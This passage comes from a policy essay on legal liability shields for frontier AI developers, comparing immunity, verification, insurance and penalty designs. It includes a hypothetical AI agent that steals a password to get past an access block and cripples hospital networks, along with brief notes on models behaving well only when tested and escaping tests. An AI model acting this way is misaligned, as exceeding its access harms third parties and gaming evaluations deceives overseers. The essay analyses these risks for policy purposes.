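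Even Anthropic's own threshold was open to interpretation. In a securities filing in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

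Reviewers have usually had less access than METR did that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August assessment, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

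There is less evidence on whether developers do what they publicly say they will do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises dating from 2023. The average score was just over half of the maximum, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores reflect only what companies had made public, so a company with a zero may have disclosed nothing rather than broken its promise. The promises were also less detailed than the safety frameworks that several laws now require.

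According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons, had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The lapse became public because the company revealed it. Readers could not have discovered it from the company's published safeguards, though an outside auditor might have.

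A badly designed shield could also discourage admissions like this one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for including alarming details that the company did not have to disclose. If such a disclosure could cost Anthropic its immunity, its lawyers would have good reason to remove it. Developers' reports therefore give an inspector a useful starting point, but immunity should not depend on them alone, because they are easy to slant and valuable when candid.

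### Documents or tested results

Ohio has tried a condition that requires more than paperwork but does not require a business to prevent every breach. Since November 2018, businesses sued over a data breach have had a defence against claims that they failed to take reasonable precautions. To use it, a business must have written and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. How extensive the programme must be depends on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. Nobody certifies the programme in advance, so a court examines it only after a breach.

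Ohio's approach is better than the Illinois waiver for AI developers because the business can't write its own standard. It is unknown whether Ohio's law has prevented any breaches, and no published study appears to compare breaches there before and after the law with those in other states. Such a study should be possible, since several states passed similar laws at different times, but its data would be incomplete because companies don't discover or report every breach.

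Congress demanded more in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects sellers of anti-terrorism products such as scanners and security services. The Department of Homeland Security reviews each product before any harm occurs and before the seller gets any protection. For the strongest protection, the department must find that the product will perform as intended and is safe for its intended use. This requirement is closer to demanding a tested result.

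Inspectors can test whether a scanner does its one job by hiding explosives in a suitcase, but a frontier model has many uses, and nobody can stage the worst of them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power handle a similar problem with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The developer has to explain why the procedures it followed make a disaster sufficiently unlikely, rather than just list them.

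In one example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that its model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more. No test could measure a risk that small, so the reviewer has to judge an argument made of many smaller claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics think safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review.

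Test results can mislead too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. Developers could also train their models on any test that a statute names.

Tests are still better than documents despite these weaknesses, because a failed test lets an inspector ask what the developer changed before releasing the model. A sensible condition would let outsiders choose some of the tests and require the developer to show how it responded to the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, since an update can make a good result obsolete within days.

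### Immunity, a presumption or a cap

The SAFETY Act offers two levels of protection. A seller whose product passes the basic review must carry insurance in an amount the department sets, and victims of a terrorist attack can't recover more than that amount from the seller. A seller whose product passes the stricter review is also presumed immune from the victims' claims. A victim can defeat that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

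The basic level has an advantage over full immunity because it makes some money available to victims and gives an insurer a reason to care about the product. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar idea borrowed from nuclear power, which would cap liability for frontier developers that obtain a federal certificate.

Nobody knows whether the SAFETY Act has made security products better. No published study appears to compare protected products with unprotected ones, and attacks are too rare to reveal a difference. No court appears to have applied the protection after an attack. The closest case followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival. MGM Resorts, which owned the site, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, seeking a ruling that it owed them nothing because it had hired a security company whose services the Department of Homeland Security had certified. It later agreed to a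 settlement of up to $800 million, so no judge ruled on whether the Act protected it.

MGM tried to avoid claims about its own hotel by relying on another company's certificate for security guards. This should worry anyone drafting a similar shield for AI, because a bank that used a certified AI agent might try the same thing. The statute would have to specify whether the shield also protects the developer's customers.

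Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law offers a smaller reward than Ohio's. A business that follows a recognised standard can avoid punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, but victims can still recover their losses. This suits a condition of uncertain value, because victims lose little if the condition turns out to be useless. But a small reward can encourage only inexpensive precautions, and a developer might decide that avoiding punitive damages isn't worth letting in an auditor.

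Lawmakers could also replace lawsuits with a compensation fund. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 50% of the money paid out in tort litigation, with much of the rest going to lawyers. In the federal programme for people injured by vaccines, they receive about 85%. A fund would answer the complaint that a shield leaves victims with nothing, but it would not make developers careful unless each developer's contribution rose with the risk it created.

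### Sudden forfeiture or graded penalties

Under the EPA's policy, a company that misses a condition loses some or all of its relief for that violation, but its other disclosures are unaffected. India's Rule 7, on its plain wording, puts all of a platform's immunity at risk over a single breach. The EPA can realistically refuse relief because doing so doesn't threaten the company's survival.

Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats also counts against forfeiture. Companies that promised to police themselves under threat were less likely to keep the promise than those that promised without one, although close surveillance helped. This fits what happened in 2021, when Twitter hired the missing officers but didn't appear to change its moderation. However, industrial plants are very different from social networks, and regulators may have threatened companies that were already the worst.

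A graded penalty may not deter a developer that saves more by breaking the rule than it pays in fines. If a developer saves $30 million by leaving out a safeguard and the fine is $1 million, it comes out $29 million ahead even if it is certain to pay. The EPA addresses this problem by recovering what the company saved before adding any punishment. If inspectors catch only half of such breaches, the total penalty would have to reach $60 million to remove the profit on average.

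Some breaches deserve more than a fine. A developer that hides a dangerous test result from its auditor defeats the purpose of the audit, so it would make sense to remove its protection for every harm connected with that result. A late report could instead bring a fine of a few thousand dollars a day. Legislators would need to write this distinction into the statute, because if they leave it to officials, a company can't tell in advance which breaches carry the heavier penalty.

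### Open rulemaking or a ministry's letter

If officials can add a condition by letter, as MeitY has proposed, they can respond to a new danger within days, but they can also add conditions that have more to do with politics than safety. Formal rulemaking requires the government to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a useless or abusive condition. That chance isn't guaranteed, since MeitY added its three-hour takedown limit after the consultation had ended.

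Rulemaking is slow, and AI rules go out of date quickly. Ball cites "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Some thresholds that legislators set before this method became common would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. He recommends regulating the whole company instead, including models it uses only internally.

Ohio keeps its condition current by referring to outside standards. When the standards body publishes a new version, a business has a year to conform to it. The law therefore changes without a new vote, but companies can't change it themselves. The disadvantage is that a private body decides who can sue, and AI developers might dominate any such body in their field.

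A condition that a developer follow its own safety framework gives the developer even more control. Between its previous risk report and the one in August, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, and the report announced them. But if immunity depended on the framework, the company could change the terms of its own protection by revising it. A statute could require an outside body to approve any change that weakens a framework, or let the old version govern models already in use.

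For emergencies, a legislature could allow binding letters that expire after 90 days unless the government turns them into a rule. It could also spare a company from losing immunity over anything it did before the letter arrived.

### One incident under three rules

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that books freight. A supplier's website blocks the agent, so it steals a contractor's password and logs in. The password also gives the agent control of part of a hospital group's network, and it shuts down the hospitals' computers for four days. The hospitals and their patients lose $1 billion.

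Tests before release had shown that the agent sometimes got around access controls. A monitor that blocks this behaviour would have cost $30 million, including the delay to the launch. It was worth buying, because it would have cut the chance of such an incident from 10% to 4%, and the expected harm from $100 million to $40 million.

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer might not have bought the monitor. Victims might have a 40% chance of winning if the developer skipped the monitor, because the evidence is hard to get and understand, and a 30% chance even if it bought the monitor, because courts make mistakes. Skipping the monitor would then cost the developer an expected $40 million in damages. Buying it would cost $42 million, including $12 million in expected damages.

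If publishing safety documents is enough to earn immunity, the developer spends $1 million on a safety protocol and a transparency report. It has no financial reason to buy the monitor, since it won't pay for the harm either way. When the hospitals sue, the developer produces the documents and the court dismisses the case. The hospitals, their patients and their insurers bear the whole $1 billion loss.

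**A rebuttable presumption after outside verification.** The developer pays a verifier $3 million. A strict verifier sees the test results and refuses a certificate until the developer installs the monitor. With the certificate, the victims' chance of winning falls to 5%. The developer's expected cost is then $35 million, less than without the certificate, so it installs the monitor and the agent becomes safer. If the incident happens anyway, the victims will probably bear the loss.

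A lenient verifier grants the certificate without requiring the monitor. The victims might then have a 10% chance of overcoming the presumption, perhaps by finding the old test results. The developer expects to pay $13 million, keeps the $30 million and releases an agent as dangerous as before.

Under **strict liability with compulsory insurance**, the hospitals have to prove only that the agent caused the damage, and the developer must carry $1 billion of cover. An insurer that checks for the monitor charges about $40 million with it and $100 million without it, before adding its own costs, so the developer buys the monitor. If the incident still happens, the insurer pays everyone in full.

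An insurer that doesn't check whether a developer has bought the monitor would have to charge the same premium either way. The developer would then save nothing on its premium by buying the monitor and would skip it, although victims would still be compensated.

| Rule | Monitor bought? | Developer's expected cost | Chance of the incident | Who bears the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for documents | No | $1 million | 10% | Victims |
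| Presumption, strict verifier | Yes | $35 million | 4% | Victims in 19 cases out of 20 |
| Presumption, lenient verifier | No | $13 million | 10% | Victims in 9 cases out of 10 |
| Strict liability, insurer checks | Yes | $70 million | 4% | Insurer |
| Strict liability, insurer doesn't check | No | $100 million | 10% | Insurer |

The figures are invented, and different ones would change some of the developer's choices. For example, if victims won more often under negligence law, the developer would buy the monitor even without a presumption. But under both of the better rules, the agent becomes safer only if someone outside the company looks at what the agent did.

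Strict liability also keeps rewarding further safety work, which a certificate does not. If spending another $10 million on safety would halve the remaining risk, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $20 million, but a certified developer would save only $1 million.

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability disrupted the American insurance market in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft makers and day-care providers sometimes could not get cover. If insurers refused to cover frontier AI, a legal duty to insure would amount to a ban. Even if they agreed, no policy could cover the largest disasters.

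### The case for no shield

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois waiver, wants developers to face more liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers know more about their systems' dangers than regulators do, and that liability gives them a reason to act on what they know. A liability shield would weaken that incentive in the areas where the government is least able to write good rules.

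Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for a developer to pay for. He proposes charging developers for that risk when something smaller goes wrong. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million incident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay only $10 million of that, because it can't lose more than it has. To make up the other $990 million, a court would have to add $9.9 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller incident happened.

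Courts would struggle to do this. A judge or jury would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, and an estimate ten times higher would raise the award roughly tenfold. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and this one would be 198 times the loss. Weil's proposal would require substantial changes in the law, but it addresses a real gap that a liability shield would widen.

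Ball objects to holding AI developers liable for what their customers do. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he considers AI a similarly basic technology. Almost any crime involves intelligence, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse and might have to pay for all of it. He also points out that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else was more to blame.

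Comparing an AI developer to a phone company or a platform is weak where the model supplies the criminal's skills. Ball's argument also does not cover the cases that have worried legislators most since the summer of 2026. He accepts that a developer should probably face liability if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. Ball and Weil are therefore much closer than their proposals suggest on harm that an AI agent causes without anyone asking for it.

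A better argument for some protection is that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for problems and admitting them. In Colorado, the Coors brewing company discovered during a costly review of its own operations that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. When it told the state, officials sought more than $1 million in fines for violations they would never have found on their own. In Short and Toffel's earlier work, companies were more likely to report violations where the law gave them immunity from prosecution for doing so.

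But that immunity protected companies from the government. The EPA's policy likewise reduces the agency's own penalties, and an injured neighbour can still sue. Since 1976, American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA within ten days have usually been able to avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Passengers can still sue the airline. These programmes encourage disclosure without taking away victims' right to sue, so they support a much narrower protection than the AI shields.

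*Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists Weil among its many contributors, recommends something similar for people who test AI systems. Auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice would get protection, as long as this left no gap in liability.

Relief from fines would not fully solve the problem for AI developers, because they may fear lawsuits from victims most. A legislature could bar victims from using a developer's prompt disclosure of an incident as evidence of fault, while letting them prove the same facts from the developer's original records. Under such a rule, victims of the Medicare breach could not have used OpenAI's email to the Australian agency as evidence of fault, but they could have used the logs of what its agent did.
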